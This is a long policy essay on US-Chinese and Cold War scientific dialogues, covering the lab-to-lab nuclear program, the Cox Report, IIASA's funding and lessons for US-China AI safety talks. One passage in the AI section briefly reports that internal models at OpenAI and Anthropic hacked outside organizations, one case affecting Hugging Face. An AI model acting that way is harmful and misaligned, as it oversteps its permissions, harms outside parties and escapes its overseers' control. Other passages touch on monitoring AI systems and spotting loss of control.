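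In 1996, the Americans made a proposal to the Chinese that looked equally harmless. Both countries would record the tremors from mining explosions, so that analysts would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out how powerful its past explosions had been. Data on the local rock, like those the teams gathered near Semipalatinsk, make even old recordings of a test easier to interpret. Participants therefore need to ask what a rival could infer by combining new data with data it already has.

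### The Cox committee's charges

In June 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee extended its investigation to the weapons laboratories that October and approved its conclusions 9–0 in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Intelligence on Cox Is Uncertain*. The White House released some of the conclusions in January 1999. According to the American Institute of Physics (1999), it agreed to publish the full report only in May, after news stories had caused a furor in Congress.

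The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's criticisms of the lab-to-lab program. The committee said that CAEP's senior managers had visited American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence". It accepted that the official discussions were supposed to cover only arms control and nuclear material accounting, but argued that Chinese visitors could meet American weapons scientists outside the sessions and identify people to target. It also said that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and that the US government had never properly weighed the program's risks against its benefits.

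The committee's objection would therefore have applied even to a perfect agenda, because the committee worried about what people might say at dinner, and an agenda covers only what they present in meetings.

In December 1999, a Stanford University research center published *The Cox Committee Report*, a rebuttal by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999). Several contributors had a stake in such exchanges. Marco Di Capua worked on Chinese affairs at Livermore, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had started the academies' talks with China, and the editor, Michael May, had directed Livermore.

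Di Capua answered the charge about informal contact by describing the precautions. At Livermore, counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, briefed American travelers on how people might try to draw information out of them, and questioned them when they came home. Chinese visitors had escorts and stayed out of classified areas, apart from courtesy calls at the director's office. Americans in China traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters, and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Di Capua concluded that no exchange had come close to information that could help China's weapons program.

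The committee had published no evidence to the contrary. Its best-known example of theft was the W-88, a compact warhead carried on submarines. A Chinese informant had given the CIA a classified Chinese document that mentioned details of the weapon. If those details were secret, somebody had leaked them, but the document did not show who or where. A 1998 intelligence review led by Admiral David Jeremiah could not work out how much China had gained from spying, meetings with scientists, published material or its own research.

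This uncertainty also limits the rebuttal. Johnston and colleagues acknowledged that the committee might have had classified evidence they could not see. A presidential advisory panel also criticized the Energy Department's security and said the department had a dismal record of resisting improvements. The committee was right to worry about the laboratories' security, but it did not show that China had used the exchanges to exploit weaknesses in it. Cox's office published a reply to Panofsky, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists in its collection on China.

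Harmless content did not protect even basic physics from suspicion. Panofsky's *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* describes a November 1998 meeting with Premier Zhu Rongji at which physicists from both countries asked for more money for research on subatomic particles. The Cox committee quoted Zhu's friendly remarks about scientific exchange under a heading on the theft of nuclear weapons designs.

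China then began to withdraw. In February 1999, its test-ban institute, which had recently become interested in joint seismic work, told the Americans that the project would have to wait. Sha Zukang, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, canceled a visit to Sandia because the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. China called off other activities in the following months. In May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which made it even less likely that the exchanges would recover quickly. The Stanford rebuttal came out about ten months after the first cancellations.

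### Wen Ho Lee

Suspicion over the W-88 fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American physicist at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, two days after *The New York Times* reported on the suspected theft. That December, prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but not with giving secrets to China.

Lee had broken security rules by copying a large amount of weapons data to computer tapes. But the government could not support the much more serious suspicion that had made him famous. He spent about nine months in jail before trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count and was released. Judge James Parker apologized to him from the bench and said that the officials responsible had embarrassed the whole nation.

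The lab-to-lab program did not resume when the government's case failed in court. *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (Nextgov, 2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was calling for the exchanges to restart, beginning with less sensitive work.

### The academy channel

The National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980 to talk with the Soviet Academy of Sciences when the two governments were not discussing nuclear arms with each other. In May 1988, Panofsky, then its chairman, tried to start similar talks with China. He already had unusual goodwill in Beijing because he was helping the government build a particle collider there.

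Wang (2019) tells the story in *Controlled Exchanges*, drawing on Panofsky's diary and Chinese memoirs. Panofsky called the list of people invited to meet him "somewhat frightening" because it included leading designers of China's nuclear weapons. About thirty people came. The only other American was an undergraduate who took notes.

The Chinese first asked Panofsky who funded his committee, CISAC. He replied that the money came from private foundations and general funds built up over the years. He also explained that CISAC's meetings with the Soviets were private and produced no joint statements, but that participants kept their governments informed. The Chinese worried that they had no equivalent organization and could not speak as independent scientists if their government paid for the talks. Panofsky said that he had faced the same imbalance with the Soviets and that informal discussion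 was still worthwhile.

A smaller group met for two days that October and discussed weapons in space, deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and limits on testing. Hu Side, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, saw little value in a treaty that banned only tests above ten kilotons. He explained that the hardest part of a thermonuclear weapon to design is its first stage, which sets off the rest, and that tests of this stage are usually below ten kilotons. Weapons designers could therefore continue most of their important work under such a treaty.

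Hu's remark gave the Americans a technical reason for China's position without describing a Chinese weapon. It was still much closer to weapons design than anything in the vault near Beijing.

The Chinese participants had little independence. Zhu Guangya, the scientist in charge of China's nuclear weapons complex, had obtained permission for the talks from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to Hu, the participants reported every night to Zhu, who suggested questions and opinions for the next day.

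Politics affected the channel. Meetings planned for 1989 or 1990 apparently did not take place after the Tiananmen crackdown. Talks resumed in California in October 1991, the year Zhu set up the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control as CISAC's permanent counterpart.

The two groups were also still meeting after the Cox Report. In the preface to the National Academies' *English-Chinese Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, dated April 2008, they wrote that they had been meeting for almost 20 years. They had agreed on the glossary project in April 2006 and held working meetings that September and twice in 2007. The preface does not list earlier meetings, so they may have paused for a year or more around 1999.

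The glossary contains about 1,000 terms. Many needed only a translation, but for others the scientists had to agree on a definition or record that people used the same words differently. The National Academies say this work led to an official glossary that the five recognized nuclear powers presented in 2015. The two groups are now preparing a second glossary, described in the National Academies' *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms*. This work is sensitive because it covers cyber operations, and the two governments have accused each other of hacking for years.

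### Why one channel lasted

The two channels differed in several ways at once:

| | Lab-to-lab program | Academy channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Joint technical work on protecting and monitoring nuclear material | Discussion of nuclear policy, testing and space weapons; later, glossaries |
| **American participants** | Serving staff of the weapons laboratories | Academic scientists and former officials, several with weapons experience |
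| **Chinese participants** | CAEP and a civilian atomic research institute | Mostly CAEP and its Beijing institute |
| **American sponsor** | Energy Department | Private foundations and academy funds at first; an Energy Department contract for the 2008 glossary |
| **Visibility** | Visits to weapons laboratories, a public demonstration | Private meetings, a few publications |
| **After 1999** | Ended | Active by 2006 at the latest, and still running |

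Neither safer subjects nor less alarming Chinese participants explain why the academy channel survived. Eight of the ten members of the Chinese glossary team worked for CAEP or its Beijing institute. Government money does not explain much either, since the Energy Department paid for both the 2008 glossary and the American side of the lab-to-lab program.

Location probably mattered more, since Sha gave it as his reason for canceling and the American scandal was about the laboratories that hosted the Chinese visitors. CISAC could meet on a university campus. Many of its American members also no longer held government jobs and so had less to lose.

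Later cooperation supports this explanation. In 2005, the two governments held another joint demonstration on managing nuclear material, this time through China's civilian nuclear agencies, so they evidently did not consider the subject itself too dangerous. But relations had also improved by then, and both countries had become more worried about nuclear terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

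Privacy may also have helped, though the evidence for this is weaker. Panofsky's committee held few public events that an accuser could attack. But a critic who discovered private meetings with Chinese bomb designers could easily have made them sound sinister. With only two channels to compare, nobody can separate the effect of privacy from the effects of location or the participants' jobs.

Careful limits on content still gave the program's defenders a list of approved subjects and let them explain why none would help China build weapons. This came too late to save the program, but it helped participants who had to defend their reputations.

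### Sharing a lock with a rival

The vault project protected nuclear material in storage. A country might have an even stronger interest in the safety of a rival's finished weapons, since an unauthorized launch could destroy its own cities. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming them without authorization. American officials described the idea publicly, partly so that the Soviets would adopt something similar.

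In his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the complexity of such technology affects how states can share it. A rival's engineers can design a simple lock themselves once they know the principle. A more advanced system is built into the weapon, and installing it requires practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Specialists may have to work side by side for a long time, which requires trust and could reveal how the weapon works. China sought American help with such locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused.

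A few nuclear cases cannot establish a general rule, particularly since American relations with Moscow and Beijing were so different. But Ding's distinction is useful for deciding how much detail to share. An American AI company can tell a Chinese one that two people must approve any copying of its models' weights. It should not send the software that enforces the rule, because an attacker could search the code for mistakes.

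### What AI topics expose

Two papers from 2025 offer different ways to choose subjects for AI talks. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues look for research that rivals could safely do together, asking whether a project could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. They conclude that verification and shared protocols may be suitable.

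Siddiqui, Ding and colleagues read more than 40 U.S. and Chinese policy and company documents for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They found considerable overlap in concerns about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms, among other subjects.

A subject is easier to propose when both sides care about it, but its details may still be unsafe to discuss. Two governments could both want more transparency, for example, but fully explaining how a company's best model works would give away valuable secrets. A convener can use the second paper to find subjects that both sides care about and the first to decide how much detail to discuss on each.

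*Shared protocols* are agreed procedures, such as the checks a developer should make before it lets an AI system act with less supervision. They expose the least because participants can write them from general principles without describing their own systems. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American experts took such material to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. Elmgren, formerly of OpenAI, spoke about using several layers of monitoring to oversee AI systems. Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a method adapted from intelligence work for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system.

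Definitions also belong in this group. Shortly before the September 2026 talks, China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments start with a narrow definition and widen it later. Scientists could do the preliminary work, as CISAC did with its glossaries. Discussing definitions would reveal few secrets, although Beijing might use a broad definition of "competition" to argue against American export controls.

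*Verification* research asks how one country could check that another is complying with an AI agreement, for instance by confirming that a data center is not training a model larger than the agreement allows. Scientists can develop such methods with ordinary chips and invented data. Testing them in a real data center is riskier, because an inspector might learn how many chips a company has or how it trains its models. The two sides could first build a test site that contains no secrets, much as the nuclear scientists did with their vault. As with the mining explosions, they should also consider what each measurement would reveal when combined with others.

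*Incident reporting* is riskier because it concerns real failures. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organizations. The OpenAI case affected Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on that case and then take questions.

Such a briefing could explain what the model did, how long it took people to notice, and how they stopped it. It should leave out any unfixed security hole. The questions afterwards would need as much preparation as the talk, since a speaker who has just described a failure could easily be drawn into saying more. An emergency that might spread to the other country belongs in the official alert channel instead, because a warning would be useless if it came after the damage. The United States kept chip export controls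 out of the discussion when it proposed that channel in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*Evaluation methods* vary in how safely they can be shared. Researchers can safely explain how to measure whether an AI model makes a novice better at a dangerous task, such as by comparing people who use the model with people who do not. But the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge may be dangerous to publish. Techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities can also help someone get around its safeguards. A developer that has seen a test can also train its model to pass it.

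Testing models that are already public is easier, because the tester needs no more access than a customer has, but companies still hesitate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. A Chinese and an American company will probably find it harder to agree than these two American competitors did.

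*Model internals* are the riskiest subject to discuss. They include weights, training methods and detailed studies of how an unreleased model works. Anyone who obtains the weights has the model itself. Scientists who want to study internals together can use a model whose weights are already public, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. They would miss features found only in the most advanced private systems, but neither side would have to reveal anything new.

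Safety research is hard to place in this order. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest work on keeping AI systems under control, and argues that such work gives no company or country a lasting advantage. It sees some benefit even if only the United States publishes, since Chinese developers could then make their models safer. This argument is persuasive for methods that detect deception or stop a model from copying itself, but less so for methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably, because these also make it a better product and a more useful military tool.

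Panofsky wanted the nuclear laboratories to put "high fences" around the small amount of information that was truly sensitive and few restrictions on the rest. His advice is helpful for AI dialogues too, because a short list of forbidden subjects is easier for participants to remember at dinner, where the Cox committee expected the trouble to start. Kelly and colleagues wrote that some of their most substantive conversations in China took place in hallways, over meals and in private meetings.

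### Concordia AI at OpenAI

In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes the account Politico published on November 18. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind had taken part in other discussions Concordia hosted.

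The visitors talked about Chinese research and safety concerns, so their hosts could learn a lot without describing OpenAI's own models. This is a sensible format for a first meeting. The American audience still revealed some of its own thinking through its questions. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and also wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. An intelligence analyst in Beijing might be glad to know that employees of a leading American company were thinking about a mutual slowdown, although many of them had already said so in public letters.

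The same subject exposes the visit to an accusation of foreign influence. Concordia's representatives said the discussions covered international efforts to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. A hostile member of Congress could describe this as a Beijing organization encouraging American engineers to give up their lead, even if no one mentioned any technical secrets. Such an accusation was more likely because, when Politico's story appeared, the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, and two Republican committee chairmen were reportedly investigating such use.

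OpenAI and Concordia could have reduced this risk by publishing the slides, since the briefing was about China's public debate and presumably contained little confidential information. They could also have met at a university, because a Chinese delegation inside OpenAI's headquarters invites the same suspicion that Sha wanted to avoid at Sandia, whatever its members discuss.

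## Who pays, who hosts and who staffs

A government can end a scientific dialogue it dislikes without banning it, by stopping payment, making the meeting place politically awkward, or casting doubt on someone who works there. The lab-to-lab program was vulnerable in all three ways because the American money, meeting rooms and scientists came from the Energy Department. A research institute near Vienna ran into similar trouble in the early 1980s but is still open.

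### An institute for both blocs

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) studies problems that many countries share, such as energy supply, pollution and aging populations. President Lyndon Johnson's staff proposed it in 1966 as one of several "bridge-building" projects with the Soviet bloc. McDonald (1998) tells its history in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, relying mostly on American documents and interviews. He worked at the institute, which is a reason for some caution about his judgment that it succeeded, but he is frank about its troubles.

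The negotiations took six years. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's former national security adviser, began them with Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official and the son-in-law of Premier Alexei Kosygin. East Germany was the main obstacle. Moscow wanted it to take part as an equal, but Western governments did not recognize it as a state. The negotiators got around this by making IIASA formally nongovernmental. Scientific organizations from twelve countries, including the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, founded it in October 1972.

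The American and Soviet members agreed to each pay a third of the budget, and the other members split the rest. An American would direct the institute and a Soviet would chair its council, where the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto.

The Americans wanted to put the institute in London or Paris because the academics they hoped to recruit had ranked Vienna very low. The Soviets preferred Vienna, partly because Austria was neutral. Austria won by offering a cheaper site at Laxenburg, outside the city, along with tax and customs privileges. France could have matched those privileges only through an agreement between governments, which the United States and West Germany would not sign if East Germany was involved.

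The two sides also disagreed about who would choose the staff. Eastern negotiators wanted national quotas and a strong say over which of their citizens went. The Americans wanted the director to decide, and they eventually got their way. This made it harder for a government to place a spy. At first the Soviet academy still gave the director, Howard Raiffa of Harvard, a list of nominees, but he could reject all of them, and within three years he was recruiting without a list.

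Raiffa assumed that some of his staff worked for intelligence services. He tolerated this, which dismayed American officials. The institute did no confidential research, and he never locked his office. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were probably there mostly to watch their own compatriots.

### How the White House cut the money

In 1981 a British magazine, *Now!*, reported that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in espionage related to North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, but he resigned immediately and went home, saying that even an allegation could damage the institute. The news reached Washington just as President Ronald Reagan was replacing efforts to build ties with Moscow with pressure on it.

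Funding was already in doubt. That year the administration proposed to halve the international budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid the American dues. The NSF chose to drop IIASA, saying that other programs mattered more, the Soviets gave too little in return, and the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration then cut it again, this time also citing national security.

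Congress rejected the original reasons a second time. On security, it deferred to the president, although it doubted that "current facts support the hypothesis of a security concern". The National Academy of Sciences reviewed classified documents and told the White House that the academy should remain a member. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told the academy to give notice of withdrawal. In his letter, he complained of Soviet abuse of the institute but also cited martial law in Poland, which did not involve anyone at Laxenburg.

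It is still unclear whether Soviet agents seriously misused IIASA. McDonald reports that some people thought the classified record fully justified the withdrawal, while others considered it an embarrassment to American intelligence. The accusation succeeded because Congress was willing to judge the quality of research but not a claim based on secret evidence. A convener today could lose public funding in the same way, with no chance to answer the charge.

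### Private money and a smaller share

The White House could stop the payments but not end the membership, because the American member was not the government. Former directors, alumni and other supporters looked for a replacement. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private scholarly society in Massachusetts, took over on January 1, 1983. The administration and the National Academy had promised not to oppose this.

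The new member raised $1.15 million for 1983 from foundations and companies, which covered 57% of its dues. The Soviet academy paid $1.92 million, as it had the year before. The other members tolerated the American shortfall for years, though most Eastern European members later reduced their own hard-currency payments.

The US withdrawal also led Britain's Royal Society to leave, and British membership ended when the organization that wanted to replace it could not find the money. Soviet leaders decided to leave as well, since they saw little reason to pay if the US government did not. Gvishiani organized a lobbying effort against leaving that eventually won over Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB. Gvishiani probably just needed the support of a very powerful man, but an American critic who learned of it could have cited it as proof that the institute served Soviet intelligence.

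The US government was slow to resume funding. In October 1985 the American Academy asked the NSF for $500,000 for six projects, and the National Security Council refused the request in March 1987. Later requests were more successful, but security checks made each review take more than a year. In 1989 the American Academy said it would withdraw unless the government restored full support by the end of the year.

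By then the Cold War was ending. An official recalled that the "fifty folks from DOD", the Defense Department, who used to argue against IIASA at meetings had stopped coming. The institute had also changed its international computer connections and let two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspect them. President George H. W. Bush wanted better research on climate change, which IIASA could help provide, and in December 1989 he decided that the United States should take part. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates full public funding from 1992 and the National Academies' return as the American member from 2003.

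Private donors funded the American seat at IIASA for about a decade, but they never came close to permanently replacing the government. IIASA did some useful work in those years, including a model of acid rain that the UN Economic Commission for Europe used in air pollution negotiations from 1986. The institute's original aim was better understanding between the blocs, but McDonald found little evidence that what individuals learned at Laxenburg regularly influenced policy in any member country.

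### Russia's membership after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, international scientific organizations had to decide whether to exclude Russian scientists because of their government's actions. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian Academy of Sciences. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its relations with Russian institutions on November 30, 2024, but continued to work with Russian scientists employed elsewhere.

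IIASA kept both the Russian and Ukrainian academies as members. Its director general signed a letter in *Nature* calling for scientific ties to continue. IIASA's *Pleas for peace* supports that call by citing the institute's Cold War record. Between 2021 and 2025, IIASA counted 31 staff from Russia and five projects with Russian funders, though some of this probably predates the invasion.

In May 2025 the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* alleged that an IIASA researcher had links to Pravfond, a Russian fund under EU sanctions. The Standard's *Austria hit with fresh spy claims after govt promises law change* added that he had worked with three colleagues who trained in Russia. Because IIASA has dozens of Russian staff, working with such colleagues proves very little.

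The researcher called the allegations entirely unfounded. According to IIASA's *Official statement on recent media coverage in Der Standard* (2025), he had never declared any such activities, which IIASA's rules would have required him to do, and an internal review found no evidence of them. The review is only mildly reassuring, because an employer can look at a contract and ask questions but cannot trace money through foreign bank accounts. The Austrian government later attached the statement to its answer to a parliamentary question, so the affair had also become a political matter in the host country.

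IIASA's finances have also become fragile. In IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director general thanks staff for measures that helped to stabilize the finances and welcomes China's decision to double its contribution from 2026. The NSF has awarded funding to support American contributions for five years. Because several members pay, no single government can easily close the institute. But a critic in Washington could point to the larger Chinese payment as a sign of influence, and IIASA would be better able to answer if it published exactly what each member pays and what it gets in return.

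### Nuclear talks with one paymaster

The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, depended much more heavily on a single government. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid almost the entire cost of its track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons between American and Chinese experts, which ran from 2004 to 2019. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reviews what the talks achieved. Santoro and Gromoll both took part in the talks, Santoro helped to organize them, and the same agency sponsored the review, so they had reasons to judge the series kindly.

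The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran the talks at first. The Pacific Forum then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School. The two main Chinese partners had ties to the People's Liberation Army and the foreign ministry. Meetings generally alternated between Beijing and Hawaii and took place about twice a year in the busiest period. They brought together scholars, retired officers and serving officials.

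The participants needed three to five years to build enough confidence to talk freely. In the early rounds, the Chinese participants read out prepared talking points, but later they disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's missile force did not attend at first, then sat silently against the back wall, and eventually gave papers. The Americans also discovered that their counterparts understood "deterrence" to mean something close to blackmail, so American talk of strengthening it would alarm them.

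China received more information than it gave. Santoro and Gromoll reply that most of what the Americans explained was already public, while the Chinese remarks were hard to get anywhere else. The defense is reasonable, although only someone with access to American intelligence could say how much the remarks added.

The unofficial talks failed in their main purpose of preparing for official ones. Beijing kept refusing to hold official talks, and in time Chinese participants argued that these were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. Washington warned that it might stop its support. This put the participants in a hopeless position, because the Chinese experts who favored official talks could not make their leaders agree. One of these experts said that Beijing "was not listening to us".

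The Chinese side did not hold the Beijing meeting planned for the fall of 2018. In May 2019 it sent a less senior delegation to Hawaii, without any missile officers, and then would not commit to a meeting in Beijing that fall. The American side suspended the series and gave China until March 2020 to reschedule, but China did not. Reuters later wrote that the Trump administration had pulled the funding, which is correct but leaves out the missed meetings. The sponsor had stopped believing that it would get what it was paying for. Santoro and Gromoll mention no accusation of foreign influence.

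Detailed nuclear talks did not resume until March 2024, though some academics met in Beijing in the fall of 2019, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024). About half a dozen American scholars and former officials spent two days in a Shanghai hotel with Chinese analysts and former officers. The State Department knew of the meeting but did not take part, and Santoro was preparing a private report for the US government. The Chinese participants said they were sure they could win a war over Taiwan without nuclear weapons and that they did not want as many warheads as the United States.

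The Chinese had given the same assurance about numbers in the earlier series. But by 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Americans had therefore lost regular contact during the years when they most needed to ask about the buildup. Earlier, they had met many of the same people often enough to tell when the Chinese were unusually confident, angry or confused.

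### What each source of money invites

Every source of money answers one suspicion and tends to raise another.

| Who pays | What this protects against | What this invites |
|---|---|---|
| One government | A charge at home that its own participants serve the rival | Suspicion abroad of intelligence gathering, and a sudden end when policy changes |
| Both governments | A complaint that one side bought the agenda | Retaliatory cuts, since neither wants to pay alone |
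| A foundation | A change of administration | Short grants, and attacks on the foundation's other causes |
| A company | A shortage of money and technical staff | A charge that the company is protecting its sales or hobbling a competitor |
| A wealthy individual | Slow official approval | Scrutiny of the donor's business and politics, and dependence on one person's interest |
| A neutral host state | Either rival's control over the meeting place | Involvement in the host's own politics and spy scandals |

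Because a Pentagon agency funded the nuclear talks, few people in Washington could accuse the Americans involved of working for Beijing. The same funding would have looked sinister in Beijing, with some justification, since one of the agency's declared aims was to learn what China wanted.

Private funding can make a dialogue harder for a government to stop, but it gives accusers a donor to investigate. Critics of the Pugwash conferences could point to the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, as critics of the data center campaign later pointed to foreign billionaires.

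Company money would be especially awkward for talks between the United States and China. If an American AI developer paid, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether it wanted to slow down its Chinese competitors. If a chipmaker paid, Americans would ask about export controls. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund that an independent administrator runs with money from several philanthropic donors and the forum, an association of leading AI developers. The fund pays for research, not dialogues, but a convener could reduce suspicion by having an independent administrator run the talks in the same way, so that no company chose the participants or the agenda.

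A mix of funding sources is probably safest, as long as at least one can pay at short notice. When IIASA opened, every check that Raiffa signed also needed the signature of his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow. The Ford Foundation gave Raiffa a discretionary fund. He spent from it and then asked the council to repay it, which it always did. A similar small reserve could also pay for one more meeting after a government or donor withdrew.

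### Who pays for the AI dialogues

Public records show only part of the funding for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the series, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, part of a third-party database, lists another grant from Coefficient Giving for the organizer's operating expenses. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

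The donors are American, so the grants don't support a claim that Beijing pays for the dialogues. A Chinese critic could instead say that an American technology fortune pays for them. An American who opposes AI regulation might object to Coefficient Giving's other grants and see the dialogues as part of the same campaign. The length of the grants is a more immediate weakness. Each Packard grant lasts twelve months, while people in the nuclear talks took at least three years to speak freely.

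An accuser could also misread the organizer's history as evidence that AI companies finance the dialogues. The Safe AI Forum started as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and had become independent by May 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). FAR.AI then reported more than $30 million in commitments for that year, including some from the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies support. But *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes money for FAR.AI's own research and growth, which is not evidence of payments to the Safe AI Forum, a separate organization.

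Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, is from neither the United States nor China, which helps. But his fortune comes from iron ore, most of which his company sells to China. Nobody has shown that this has affected the talks, though it is the first thing a hostile researcher would find. Brookings would do better to explain the connection before someone else does, and to disclose the size of the support and any conditions on it.

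### John Allen and Qatar

Brookings has already been through an inquiry into foreign influence. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was president of Brookings when the talks with Tsinghua began, and he took part in them. In June 2022, court filings revealed that the FBI was investigating him for secretly lobbying for Qatar. Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ drops probe into former Brookings president's lobbying* (2023) calls Qatar a major funder of Brookings.

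The alleged lobbying dated from June 2017, a few months before Allen became president. According to an FBI affidavit summarized in PBS's *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*, he traveled to Qatar, advised its leaders on how to influence American policy, and promoted their views to White House officials and members of Congress. Investigators also accused him of giving a false account of events and withholding documents. Responsible Statecraft's *Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar* (2022) reported that he was already affiliated with Brookings in 2017 and had allegedly used his Brookings email account for the work.

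Allen resigned within days. A spokesperson said this would let Brookings continue its mission "without distraction". In January 2023 his lawyer announced that the Justice Department had closed the investigation without charges. The department declined to comment, but an anonymous law enforcement official confirmed the decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News. The decision not to prosecute does not show that the allegations were false, but no court ever tested them.

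None of the published allegations concerned China or AI. But an accuser could have truthfully written that the FBI had investigated a leader of the American side on suspicion of secretly working for a foreign government, and many readers would have assumed it was China's.

The talks continued after Allen left. Like Belozerov in 1981, he resigned before anyone had proved anything, and his institution carried on. Brookings could manage without him partly because other people, including Ryan Hass, had attended from the start and knew their Chinese counterparts. A dialogue that relies on one well-known person for its invitations, donors and contacts in Beijing could collapse after a similar resignation, even if the accusation was never proved.

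## Standing with one's own government and public

A dialogue with secure funding and several experienced organizers can still fail if nobody in the participants' own government wants to hear from them. Officials listen to people they trust, and they tend to trust people who mostly agree with them. But if participants only defend official policy, the other side could learn as much from official statements. If they criticize it too freely, officials may ignore them, and accusers can say they have changed sides.

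The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs struggled with this problem for much of the Cold War. They grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London in July 1955. The manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and others, called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. The first meeting took place two years later in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, with four participants from the Soviet Union.

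The organizers worried about their reputation at home from the start. Official histories count 22 participants in 1957, but the organizers left a 23rd, the left-wing Australian physicist Eric Burhop, off the list so that the meeting would look more politically moderate. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) reports that the leaders also used the word "peace" carefully, because many people in the West associated it with Soviet propaganda, and that they looked for Western scientists from both the left and the right, including some with government connections.

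### Cyrus Eaton's money

Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist who had grown rich in American steel and railroads, owned the house in Pugwash and paid for the first three conferences. He let the scientists choose their own agenda, but he had strong opinions about foreign policy and a talent for publicity. In a television interview in May 1958 he likened the FBI to the Gestapo. He entertained the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1959 and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize the next year. He often mentioned the scientists in his speeches, so American conservatives attacked them along with him.

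In September 1959 Eaton asked the organizing committee to endorse Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Russian-born biophysicist who led the American group, refused. He said that scientists from both blocs could keep meeting only if the conferences avoided public statements that seemed to support one side.

A year later, Rabinowitch and two colleagues announced in American newspapers and journals that Eaton would attend future conferences only as a guest. The committee had also considered dropping the name Pugwash, but its Soviet members thought well of Eaton and argued against it.

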